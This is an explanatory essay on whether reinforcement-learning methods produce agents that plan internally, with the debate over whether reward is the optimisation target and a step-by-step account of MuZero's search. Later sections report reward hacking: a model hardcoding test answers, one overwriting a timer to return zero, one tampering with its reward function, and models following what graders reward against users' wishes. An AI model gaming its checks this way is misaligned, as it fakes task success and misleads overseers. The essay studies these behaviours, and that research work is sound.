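# Whether different training methods for reward-maximising agents converge on explicit planning

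## Training methods, and what counts as planning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent acts in an environment and learns from a reward, a number that scores what happens. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board games, control simulated robots and solve problems in mathematics and code. Some training methods build a search through possible futures into the program, while others only increase the frequency of actions that led to high reward. Researchers disagree about whether the simpler methods also produce agents that work out consequences before they act, and answering that question requires a definition of planning strict enough to test.

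### A grid with one gap

In an example grid of fifteen squares, the agent starts at A, the goal is at X, and two wall blocks (#) leave a single gap in the top row.

```
.  .  .  .  .
A  .  #  .  X
.  .  #  .  .
```

A state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, which here means the agent's square and the position of the blocks. In each state the agent chooses to move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. Every move earns a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches X or has made fifty moves.

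The return is the total reward from some moment on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the shortest route (up, four times right, down) has a return of −6, and an agent that wanders for twenty moves gets −20. A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Nowadays it is usually a neural network that takes in the state $s$ and puts out a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$.

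### Six ways to train an agent

Policy gradient methods start with a network that moves more or less at random, let it run, and then shift its weights so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely. The basic version, REINFORCE, changes the weights after each episode by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\,\bigl(G_k - b(s_k)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

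Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network and $\eta$ for the step size. The sum runs over the $T$ actions of the episode; $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, $G_k$ is the return from that step on, and $\gamma^{k-1}$ makes later steps count less. The baseline $b(s_k)$ estimates the return expected from $s_k$. The last factor is a gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights to make $a_k$ more likely in $s_k$. Suppose the baseline at A is −16 and the agent happens to reach the goal in ten moves. For its first move, the return minus the baseline is +6, so that move becomes more likely. If the agent had needed twenty moves, the difference would have been −4, and the same move would have become less likely. The method counts as model-free because no term in the rule represents where an action leads.

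A model-based agent has an extra component, a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the work into learning this model and planning with it. On the grid, the model would predict that moving right from the top square of the second column leads into the gap. A search procedure uses the model to simulate sequences of actions, then uses the resulting returns to evaluate the first move. With four possible moves per step, there are 4,096 six-move sequences, so practical tree search mostly explores promising branches. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is the standard example of tree search with a learned model.

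Return-conditioned prediction needs no search and no trial and error by the agent. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recorded behaviour. Each step listed the return still to come, the state and the action, and the network had to predict the action. To use the network, one requests a high return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. On the grid, a request for −6 becomes a request for −5 after the first move. Their introductory example is a shortest-path problem much like the grid problem. The model was trained only on random walks, but it produced optimal paths when they requested the highest return.

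Search can also serve as a teacher. In the scheme that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named Expert Iteration, a tree search plays the expert and a network the apprentice. The search visits each action $a$ from position $s$ some number of times, $n(s,a)$, out of $n(s)$ visits in all, and training minimises

$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

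so that the network's probabilities come to match the shares of visits. The improved network then guides the next round of search. In an early test on the board game Hex, before any such second round, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, a search that ran 10,000 simulations for every move. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

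Evolution strategies ignore individual actions altogether. The procedure makes $N$ copies of the network, adds a random vector $\epsilon_i$, scaled by a small number $\sigma$, to the weights of each copy, and lets every copy run. It then moves the original weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $Z_i$ measures how far copy $i$'s reward lay above or below the average, in standard deviations. As *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) puts the contrast, policy gradient methods add randomness to the actions at every step, and evolution strategies add it to the weights once, at the start of an episode. A copy that happens to favour "up" on the left of the grid reaches X sooner, and the weights drift towards it. The method long worked only on small networks. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) studies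 it on language models, in one setting with a population of just sixteen, and *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a competitor there to GRPO, a common policy gradient method.

Language models usually go through two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. The second uses reinforcement learning and treats the model as a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the reward often comes only at the end, as in the work that *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018) reviews. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses a case close to the grid, in which the model receives a start and a target in a network of nodes and has to write out a path between them.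 The policy gradient loss there is the reward times the log-probability of each word, plus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

### What the training leaves open

All of this describes how a network gets its weights, but not what the finished network computes when it picks a move. Anthony and colleagues wrote that networks trained with REINFORCE and a related model-free method "make action selections with no lookahead". That is true of the program around the network, which contains no search, but the network itself could still compute some lookahead internally.

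Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, argued that a large enough general-purpose network "can in principle learn its own algorithm for approximate planning". The update rule favours any weight change that raises the return, whatever the mechanism. When there are too many layouts to memorise, a network that simulates moves internally may well get a higher return than one that stores responses. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that such mechanisms can arise. It analyses a network that learned a puzzle game by model-free training, and identifies weights that encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model. The term "model-free" therefore describes the training method and the program, but doesn't reliably indicate what the network has learned.

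Using search or a world model in training also doesn't establish that the agent plans when it acts. The apprentice in Hex matched a search without running one, but it may have learned either to search internally or to have very good intuitions about positions. A world model may serve only to generate practice during training and play no part when the agent acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this background planning from decision-time planning, which is the sense meant here.

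### Three conditions, three forms

Older definitions of decision-time planning took an explicit world model for granted, so they could not even pose the question for a model-free agent. Bush and colleagues, who needed a definition for such an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, dropped that requirement. A plan, in their usage, is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

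1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence it when it acts.

A network that has memorised the moves "up, right, right, right, right, down" and replays them in order has a plan and follows it, but it fails the second condition because it never checks where the plan leads. A network that computes a good route but then chooses its moves by some other rule fails the third. Look-ahead means using represented future moves to choose the present one. It is weaker than planning because it doesn't require any evaluation.

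Guez and colleagues preferred to define planning by its effects. They saw no good reason to deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They therefore tested the agent's behaviour, checking whether it copes with new layouts, learns from little data and performs better with more time to compute. This approach is sensible for someone who only wants the puzzles solved, but it is less useful for finding out whether different training methods converge on one mechanism, since two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tried.

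Planning that meets the three conditions can be built-in, internal or written. Built-in planning is a search that programmers wrote into the agent, as in MuZero. Internal planning is a procedure that the network learned and carries out in its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. In language models, researchers also call this latent planning. Written planning is text. For example, a language model given a description of the grid may write that the lower rows are closed and the top row is open, and then answer "up". Even then, the third condition needs checking, because a model can reach its answer by different reasoning from what it wrote. Built-in and internal planning can also overlap. Bush and colleagues list agents whose designers supplied a world model and let the network learn some or all of the search.

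On the grid, one agent plans and another follows a heuristic, a learned rule that links features of the present situation to an action without predicting anything. When the heuristic agent is left of the wall, it goes up to the top row and then right. Once it is past the wall, it goes right to the last column and then down. Both agents reach X in six moves, from the same start and through the same squares. The lower block then moves to the top row, so that the gap is at the bottom.

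```
.  .  #  .  .
A  .  #  .  X
.  .  .  .  .
```

If the planner's model includes the new layout, the planner goes down, across and up, and scores −6 again. The heuristic agent goes up and right, meets the block, and pushes against it until the episode ends at −50. A slightly better heuristic, "go to the row with the gap, cross, then go to the row of the goal", also predicts nothing but still reaches the goal in the new layout. Telling this heuristic apart from planning would require a grid with a second gap that opens into a dead end.

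### What the evidence can show

The simplest test is to give the agent more time to think. Guez and colleagues did this at the start of an episode, before the agent committed to a strategy, and counted how many more puzzles it solved. A rule that a network applies in a single pass would not benefit from the extra steps, so a gain suggests that the network computes in stages. It does not show what happens in those stages. A network might need several passes just to carry the position of the gap across the grid to the agent's square. Bush and colleagues therefore treat the gain as planning-like behaviour that other mechanisms could produce.

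Tests of adaptation come from psychology, where Edward Tolman ran rats through mazes and then changed the maze. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated these tests on gridworlds. When a barrier blocks the learned path, an agent that computes values from a one-step model reroutes as soon as it learns of the barrier, but an agent that has only stored the value of each square must first walk the new routes. They place the successor representation between these two. It is a stored table of how often the agent can expect to visit each square from every other. An agent using it can adjust immediately when the goal moves, by multiplying the stored visits by the new rewards, but it fails when a wall moves because the stored visits are then wrong. Success after a change of reward is therefore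 weak evidence for planning. Success after a detour is better evidence, though the gap-seeking heuristic would also pass that test.

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* points out that an agent's failures can also reveal which shortcuts it takes, such as reusing old calculations. But planners also fail when their model is out of date. In *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps*, a simulated agent that plans on a learned map met a new wall partway through a trial. Collisions rose sharply, and in 9 of 64 runs it did not find the goal again within the time limit.

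A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues used linear probes. For a given square, the probe takes the activations $g$ at that place and computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "the agent will next enter this square from below" or "never". They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board for comparison. If that probe did equally well, the first probe's success would not show that the network had computed the information itself.

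A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, the heuristic agent on the original grid always takes the same route, so a probe could learn to predict from the agent's current square alone that it will later pass through the gap. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews some experiments in which the network relied on what the probe had found and others in which it did not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore accepts probes only as a source of hypotheses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. A failed probe also proves little, because the network may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

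Interventions directly test whether the network uses a representation, by changing its activations while it runs and observing what it does. Bush and colleagues reused the vectors their probes had learned, adding $w_k$ to $g$ at a chosen square to make the network represent answer $k$ there. On a grid with a short and a long route, one would add the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route. If the agent then takes the long route, and random vectors of similar size have no such effect, the representation helps to cause the behaviour and the third condition holds.

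Even so, an added vector may push the network into a state it never enters on its own, or change the next move without affecting any plan. The evidence is more convincing when the rest of the decoded route also changes to fit the intervention. The second condition is the hardest to establish, because a network could follow a represented route without ever having evaluated it. Bush and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation in how plans develop. In some levels, the decoded plan at first follows a route that looks promising but cannot work, then changes to a longer one over the opening steps of the episode.

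## The dispute over whether all methods lead to planning

Much of this dispute took place in comment threads on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, argues that training tends to produce agents that plan wherever planning helps, even if the training method contains no planning. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, and a commenter who posts as faul_sname think that training may just as well produce a collection of heuristics. Branwen and Turner also disagree about what a planning agent would aim at. This is a separate question, because an agent can predict the consequences of every move and still prefer something other than reward.

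### Branwen's case for convergence

One thread discussed a hundred copies of an imaginary stamp-collecting program, trained in parallel. Every ten days, gradient descent adjusts each copy's weights, and every fifty days a second process replaces the weights of the fifty least successful copies with those of the fifty most successful. The slower process can favour copies that give up stamps now to get more later, even when gradient descent only strengthens behaviour that gains stamps quickly.

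Branwen expected this arrangement to favour planners as well. An agent with a model of its surroundings can predict a loss before it happens, whereas one that only repeats what worked changes only after suffering the loss. Suppose each collector buys ten stamps a day from one shop, and on day 11 the shop puts up a notice that it will close for good that evening. A planner reads the notice and switches to another shop the next morning. A collector that runs on habit keeps visiting the closed shop until its weights next change, at the end of day 20, and misses 90 stamps. By day 50 the planner has 500 stamps and the other collector has at most 410, so the second process is more likely to copy the planner.

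Copying can only spread a planner that already exists, so training has to produce one first. Branwen cites the example of evolution, which has no model of the world and no foresight, yet produced people who plan their moves in Go. A simple training method therefore does not imply simple agents. His essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern, in which a slow, wasteful outer process trains a fast, efficient inner one. The outer process measures success by real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy, while the inner process uses its own measure, which may be wrong.

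Branwen gives an example in an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. An agent chooses between two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 1 while the right one gives 0. REINFORCE trains a network with no input and no memory to pull the left lever. If the rewards are swapped after training stops, the network keeps pulling left. Branwen then imagines a recurrent network, which carries information from each step to the next, and which receives its past rewards as input. REINFORCE trains this network while the rewards are swapped from time to time, and then its weights are fixed. After another swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching.

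A Bayesian calculation can give the same behaviour. Suppose the good lever pays on 80% of pulls and the bad one on 20%, and the odds that a swap has just happened start at 1 to 1,000. Each failure multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After five failures in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, so a swap is slightly more likely than not.

Branwen concludes that a model-free method has produced a model-based agent. The example shows that a network can adapt without any change to its weights, but it falls short of planning. Branwen himself gives a one-line rule that could replace the recurrent network using a tiny fraction of the computation. The rule repeats the last choice if the recorded rewards total more than five and otherwise switches, so it adapts without predicting anything.

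His remaining argument concerns agents that contain a search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combines a tree search with a network that learns from the search's results. Branwen calls the network a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the search from computing them again. A program with a cache still computes the same function, only faster. This description is fair for the whole program but less informative about the network alone, which has to extrapolate to positions unlike any the search has visited. faul_sname made the same distinction, classing AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as model-based as a whole but its policy network alone as model-free.

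### Three conditions for planning to win

faul_sname expected the stamp training to produce a program that repeats the kinds of behaviour that led to stamps in the past. Some of that behaviour could be far-sighted. A collector might save money every spring because collectors that did so bought more at the summer fair, without ever comparing the expected results of saving and spending.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes how reward can strengthen a heuristic. In the REINFORCE rule, the return only scales the change to the weights, and no term requires the network to predict the return. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever led to that action, which may be a rule such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. In November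 2022 he corrected this, saying it was not true in general, and wrote instead that training makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Under either wording, training can strengthen a heuristic, or a planning procedure if the network already has the beginnings of one.

faul_sname accepted that planning could still come out on top, provided that three things hold:

1. The agent's model is accurate enough that the action it rates highest is not simply the one it overrates most.
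2. Nothing in the environment exploits the model's errors.
3. No policy that works without predicting consequences is easier to find and does better with the same amount of computation.

The commenter did not expect all three to hold outside toy problems, and Branwen rejected each of them as an objection to planning.

On accuracy, Branwen replied that most agents have too few options for overrating to matter. A rat in a T-shaped maze, for example, can only go left or right. He added that overrating an option can be useful, because the agent tries it and learns its true worth, and that agents without a world model misjudge values too. Suppose the stamp collector has offers from a thousand strangers, and its model rates the offers of ten frauds above all the honest ones. If it compares two offers picked at random, it meets a fraud about one time in fifty. If it compares all thousand, it chooses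 a fraud every time, while a collector with the habit of using one honest shop never does. More search therefore makes the planner worse until experience corrects its model. Branwen is right about the long run if each fraud loses the collector only one day's stamps, because the planner soon recovers, but not if a single fraud bankrupts it before it can use what it learned.

As an example of exploitation, faul_sname pointed to Go, where researchers had trained opponents that beat the strong program KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudges. KataGo uses tree search, and Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, so planning should work there if it works anywhere. Branwen answered that agents without a model can also be exploited. In his account, networks trained by policy gradients are more vulnerable to such attacks, and DeepMind moved from AlphaGo to AlphaZero partly because policy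 gradients could not fix the program's delusions. A dealer could indeed exploit a collector that always uses one shop by raising the price a little every week. The KataGo result shows that a program that searches can still have weaknesses, but it would count against Branwen only if the same opponents did less damage to a program that never searches.

The condition about easier policies is the hardest for Branwen to dismiss. He called it irrelevant because the argument assumed there was useful planning to do, and complained that nobody had mentioned limits on computation. But even when planning would help, an agent can sometimes do just as well without looking ahead. If shops always put up a notice before they close, the rule "when a notice appears, use the other shop" also collects 500 stamps. Planning gains an advantage when the foreseeable changes are too varied for such rules. Twenty yes-or-no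 facts about shops, prices and deliveries can combine in more than a million ways, and a planner can work out the consequences of a combination it has never met. Even then, a handful of rules may cover nearly all the combinations that occur.

Branwen also doubted that model-free agents need fewer resources, because policy gradients require enormous amounts of experience and he knew of no model-free Go program as good as AlphaZero or MuZero. This evidence is about training methods, while faul_sname's condition is about finished policies. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that all methods lead to planning. If policy gradients reliably produced agents that plan as well as a built-in search does, programmers would gain little by writing the search themselves. Branwen can answer that policy gradients would produce such agents with far more training, but then the methods would converge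 only after the point where most training stops.

His concessions bring him closer to his opponents. In the answer about the two levers, he wrote that planning takes a lot of computation and heuristics take little, so it often makes sense to train a heuristic policy to copy a planner. Elsewhere he imagined a version of the board game Othello with a button that wins on the first move. The best possible agent would press it and learn nothing else about Othello. Chess endgame databases are a real example. They contain perfect play for every position with few pieces but no predictive model of chess, because whatever calculation produced them is no longer needed.

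Turner added that many different networks can implement the same optimal policy, some with a world model and some with heuristics. He also noted that developers stop training language models long before they reach an optimum. Branwen agreed that most agents will not converge fully outside simple problems. He expected large general models to keep much of their knowledge of the world, and smaller models trained to copy them for one job to lose it. On this view, the outcome depends on the environment, the data and the amount of training. Varied and changing tasks should favour planning, while long training on one fixed task may remove it.

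### What a planner aims at

Turner's essay is mainly about goals. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The definition does not require search or an internal representation of reward, so a reward optimiser need not plan. A planner also need not be a reward optimiser. On the grid from the previous section, two agents might plan the same six moves to X, one because it aims to reach X and the other because it aims to raise the number that records its score.

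The essay argues that training does not usually produce the second kind of agent. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the rubbish-related computations that led to it. If the robot later learns that the button changes its network, it still has no reason to seize the button, since training never strengthened any wish for such changes. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

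Turner answers the obvious objection that training selects agents for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. He also uses Branwen's favourite example, evolution, against him, since it selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

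Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy do not change his mind. One method they cover, value iteration, keeps a table with the value $V(s)$ of every state and repeatedly applies

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. A large reward in a distant state raises the value of the states next to it, then of their neighbours, until the agent travels across the world to collect it. The guarantee depends on the method taking every state and action into account. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and one that never tries seizing the button never receives an update for doing so.

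In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient training, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. Turner told Branwen that he should have said this at the start. Branwen thinks this restriction removes most of the essay's interest, because he considers pure policy gradient agents largely obsolete. He also thinks the essay's claim is false even for these methods, since a policy gradient can train a network that learns to pursue reward by modelling its environment. His two-lever example does not establish this second point. The recurrent network receives its past rewards as an input, and its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward. The example never separates reward from task completion, so the network's behaviour cannot show which it pursues.

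### The argument over AlphaZero

Branwen asked in what sense a tree search fails to optimise the reward. Turner conceded that a search which evaluates outcomes by the reward itself does optimise it, as he had always said of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for maximum reward by definition. He would not say the same of AlphaZero, because its search usually stops long before the end of the game and uses a learned evaluator to score the position. In Turner's view, the whole system may therefore optimise something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

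Branwen replied that enough search corrects the evaluator. If the tree grows until every line reaches the end of the game, the search relies only on real results, so the evaluator's mistakes no longer matter. As evidence, he pointed out that such programs give up territory when ahead in Go to make a narrow win safer, and take large risks when behind, because their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. A program that had merely learned to favour territory would not play this way.

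How far search corrects an evaluator is partly a matter of arithmetic. A search that looks $d$ steps ahead and then consults an evaluator $v$ gives a line of play the value

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_{t+d-1} + \gamma^d v(s_{t+d})$$

If $v$ is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, this total is never wrong by more than $\gamma^d \epsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and twenty steps, that is about an eighth of $\epsilon$. But board games normally have no discount ($\gamma = 1$), so the bound stays at $\epsilon$ at any depth until the search reaches finished games. Deeper search still helps in practice, because positions near the end are easier to judge, but in the opening no computer can search every line of play to the end. Branwen's claim is therefore true if search is unlimited, but Turner's doubt is about the limited search that programs actually run.

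Turner and Branwen disagree partly about words. Turner treats winning as something that merely accompanies the reward signal, while Branwen holds that a program that plays to win is optimising the reward, because the rules of the game define one in terms of the other. An experiment could still separate their views by changing the rule that scores finished games so that a loss scores +1, while leaving the evaluator unchanged. Near the end of a game, where the search reaches final positions, the program would start losing on purpose. In the opening, the evaluator would still guide it towards positions that used to win. Turner suggested that the share of the computation that comes from search while the agent is running is probably the key factor, and this experiment would measure something close to that share.

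### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models from human feedback, raised a different objection to Turner's essay. He agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking policies over time.

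The argument depends on rewards being imperfect, which in practice they nearly always are. Suppose a model writes programs, an automatic test decides the reward, and the test is faulty in five of every hundred tasks. A model that always writes the correct program earns 95 rewards, while one that works out what the test will accept earns 100. In Turner's example, the red object is perfectly correlated with reward, so training doesn't favour pursuing one over the other. Here the two policies earn different rewards during ordinary training, and each faulty test pushes the weights towards predicting what the test will accept.

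Turner answered that an agent influences its own training data. He imagined an agent that has learned to value raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and that could walk through a maze to a blueberry, which gives 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries in future, it may stay out of the maze, and that training never happens. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, found it bizarre that an agent would have this foresight and still avoid the blueberry, since it could also foresee the larger reward. He was ready to bet that EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero, would go for the blueberry. The bet seems reasonable for an agent programmed to pick the plan with the highest predicted reward, but it doesn't settle what an agent would do if it had learned both its planning and its preferences.

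In another comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner, described how an agent might come to want task completion from its first few experiences and later protect that aim. Lukas Finnveden commented that this was plausible if reward and task agree almost perfectly except in rare cases, such as when the agent seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if small differences occur all the time, because an agent cannot avoid them. Richard Ngo added that an agent might settle on other goals before training converges, even without deliberately avoiding anything. Faulty tests often make reward and task differ, so Christiano's argument is stronger for a model that learns to predict its grader than for one that learns to seize control of the reward.

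Cold Takes, in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, proposes a way to test the sceptics' view. Sceptics would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red, and then describe training that rewards using it, for example by rewarding the model for approaching red objects. They would have to predict correctly that the trained model will do something else, such as approach purple objects. According to the appendices, such results would probably be hard to produce. Turner could accept that and still object to the comparison, because in his examples a simpler aim earns the same reward, whereas approaching purple objects would earn less.

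### Differences in words and differences in predictions

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "model-based". Branwen applies it to what an agent has learned, so he counts a language model that learned from text written by people who plan as model-based. Turner, in his note, uses "model-free" only for the training, so both labels can fit the same language model. Chris van Merwijk, who had earlier helped describe how a trained network can acquire its own objective, made a similar point about calling reward an "objective". He agreed with Turner about what reward does to the weights and saw the rest as a choice of terms.

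The term "reward hacking" causes the same trouble. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two things. In one, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In the other, a model cheats on a task described in its instructions. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, instead distinguishes specification gaming, such as a language model writing the expected answers into a program rather than solving the problem, from reward optimisation, by which he means raising the reward signal for its own sake. In another comment, under his forum name, TurnTrout, he described a cheating model as optimising for passing the tests. Branwen has cited the same kind of cheating as proof that language models optimise reward.

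The boundary between specification gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. One reader of Turner's 2025 essay mentioned a model that had to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. If the timer had been part of the reward function, overwriting it would have been reward tampering. For most practical purposes, the two cases look equally bad.

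The participants disagree about predictions as well as terms. Turner expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both tries to influence its reward signal and, across varied tasks, chooses reward without task completion more than 70% of the time. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment measured tampering, so it cannot show whether a model picks its ordinary actions for their expected reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had experimental data on that question.

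He also considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about it. He has withdrawn that argument because language models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins.

Newer evidence supports part of Christiano's objection. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that as reinforcement learning went on, successive versions of an OpenAI model increasingly did what they believed their grader would reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He expects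 better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary of an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This fits his earlier argument, since a model has less to gain from predicting a grader's mistakes when the grader is more accurate.

The finding by Højmark and colleagues does not meet Turner's criteria, which require an attempt to influence the reward signal. It also does not establish whether the model plans. A model that compares possible answers by the reward it predicts for each would respond to a change in its beliefs about the grader, but so would a model that has learned the rule "find out what the grader likes and do that".

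## MuZero: planning built into the agent

MuZero meets the definition of planning by design, because it searches through possible futures before every move and uses the results to choose. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and that it beat the best model-free agent then available on 42 of 57 Atari games. MuZero is therefore a natural standard for judging agents without built-in search, though it may still owe most of its skill to the network that guides its search.

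### One decision, step by step

MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function $h$ turns recent observations, such as the last eight board positions in Go, into a set of numbers called the hidden state, $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, which estimates the return from that state onward.

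The dynamics function is an unusual world model because it is trained only to produce hidden states that lead to correct predictions of rewards, values and actions. Those states don't have to match the real board. AlphaZero runs almost the same search with a perfect simulator, which supplies the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero checks the rules only for the move it is about to play. Further down the search tree it relies on its own predictions, and the search can continue past the end of the game.

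The search consists of many simulations, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each one starts at $s^0$ and moves down the tree, taking at every state $s$ the action $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad C(s) = 1.25+\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{N(s)+1}{19{,}652}\Bigr)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times they took it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all actions in that state. $P(s,a)$, the prior, is the probability that the prediction function assigns to $a$. The first term favours actions with high returns so far, and the second favours actions with a high prior but few visits. The factor $C(s)$ stays close to 1.25 until a state has thousands of visits.

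When a simulation reaches an action that no earlier one has tried, $g$ computes the new state and $f$ evaluates it. The search then goes back up the path. For each action on the path it combines the predicted rewards and the value of the new state into a discounted return $G$, and it updates

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N\,Q+G}{N+1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N+1$$

One example is a puzzle with a reward of 1 for solving it, no other rewards and no discount. The first move is left or right, and the network's prior is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. Both scores start at zero, and in this example the tie goes to left, which has the higher prior.

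| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | First move | Value of new state | Left: $Q$, visits | Right: $Q$, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.4 | 0.40, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | left | 0.2 | 0.30, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | right | 0.7 | 0.30, 2 | 0.70, 1 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.13 | right | 0.9 | 0.30, 2 | 0.80, 2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | right | 0.8 | 0.30, 2 | 0.80, 3 |

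The second simulation looks two moves ahead and reaches a poor position, which lowers the average value of moving left. Moving right then has the higher score because the search has not yet tried it, and its first value is high enough that the remaining simulations also go right. After five simulations, right has three visits and left has two.

MuZero picks each move with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the move's visit count. At the start of training the temperature $T$ is 1, so it would go right 60% of the time. Late in training $T$ is 0.25, so this rises to $3^4/(2^4+3^4)$, or 84%. Without search, the network would have preferred left. The simulated paths are plans, and MuZero uses the values to compare their predicted consequences and the visit counts to choose its move, so all three conditions for planning hold.

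### How search trains the network

MuZero stores the games it plays and trains on them. From a stored position, training runs the model forward along the next five moves that the agent really made, and compares its predictions with what happened:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Bigl[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Bigr]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three functions $\ell$ measure how far the predicted reward $r^k$, value $v^k$ and action probabilities $p^k$ are from their targets, and the last term penalises large weights. The target $u$ is the real reward, and $\pi$ is the distribution of the search's visits. The target $z$ is the final result in board games; in Atari it combines ten steps of real reward with the search's estimate of what follows. In the puzzle, training would therefore move the prior from 60/40 towards 40/60, and the next search would start from a better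 guess. Expert Iteration and AlphaZero use the same loop.

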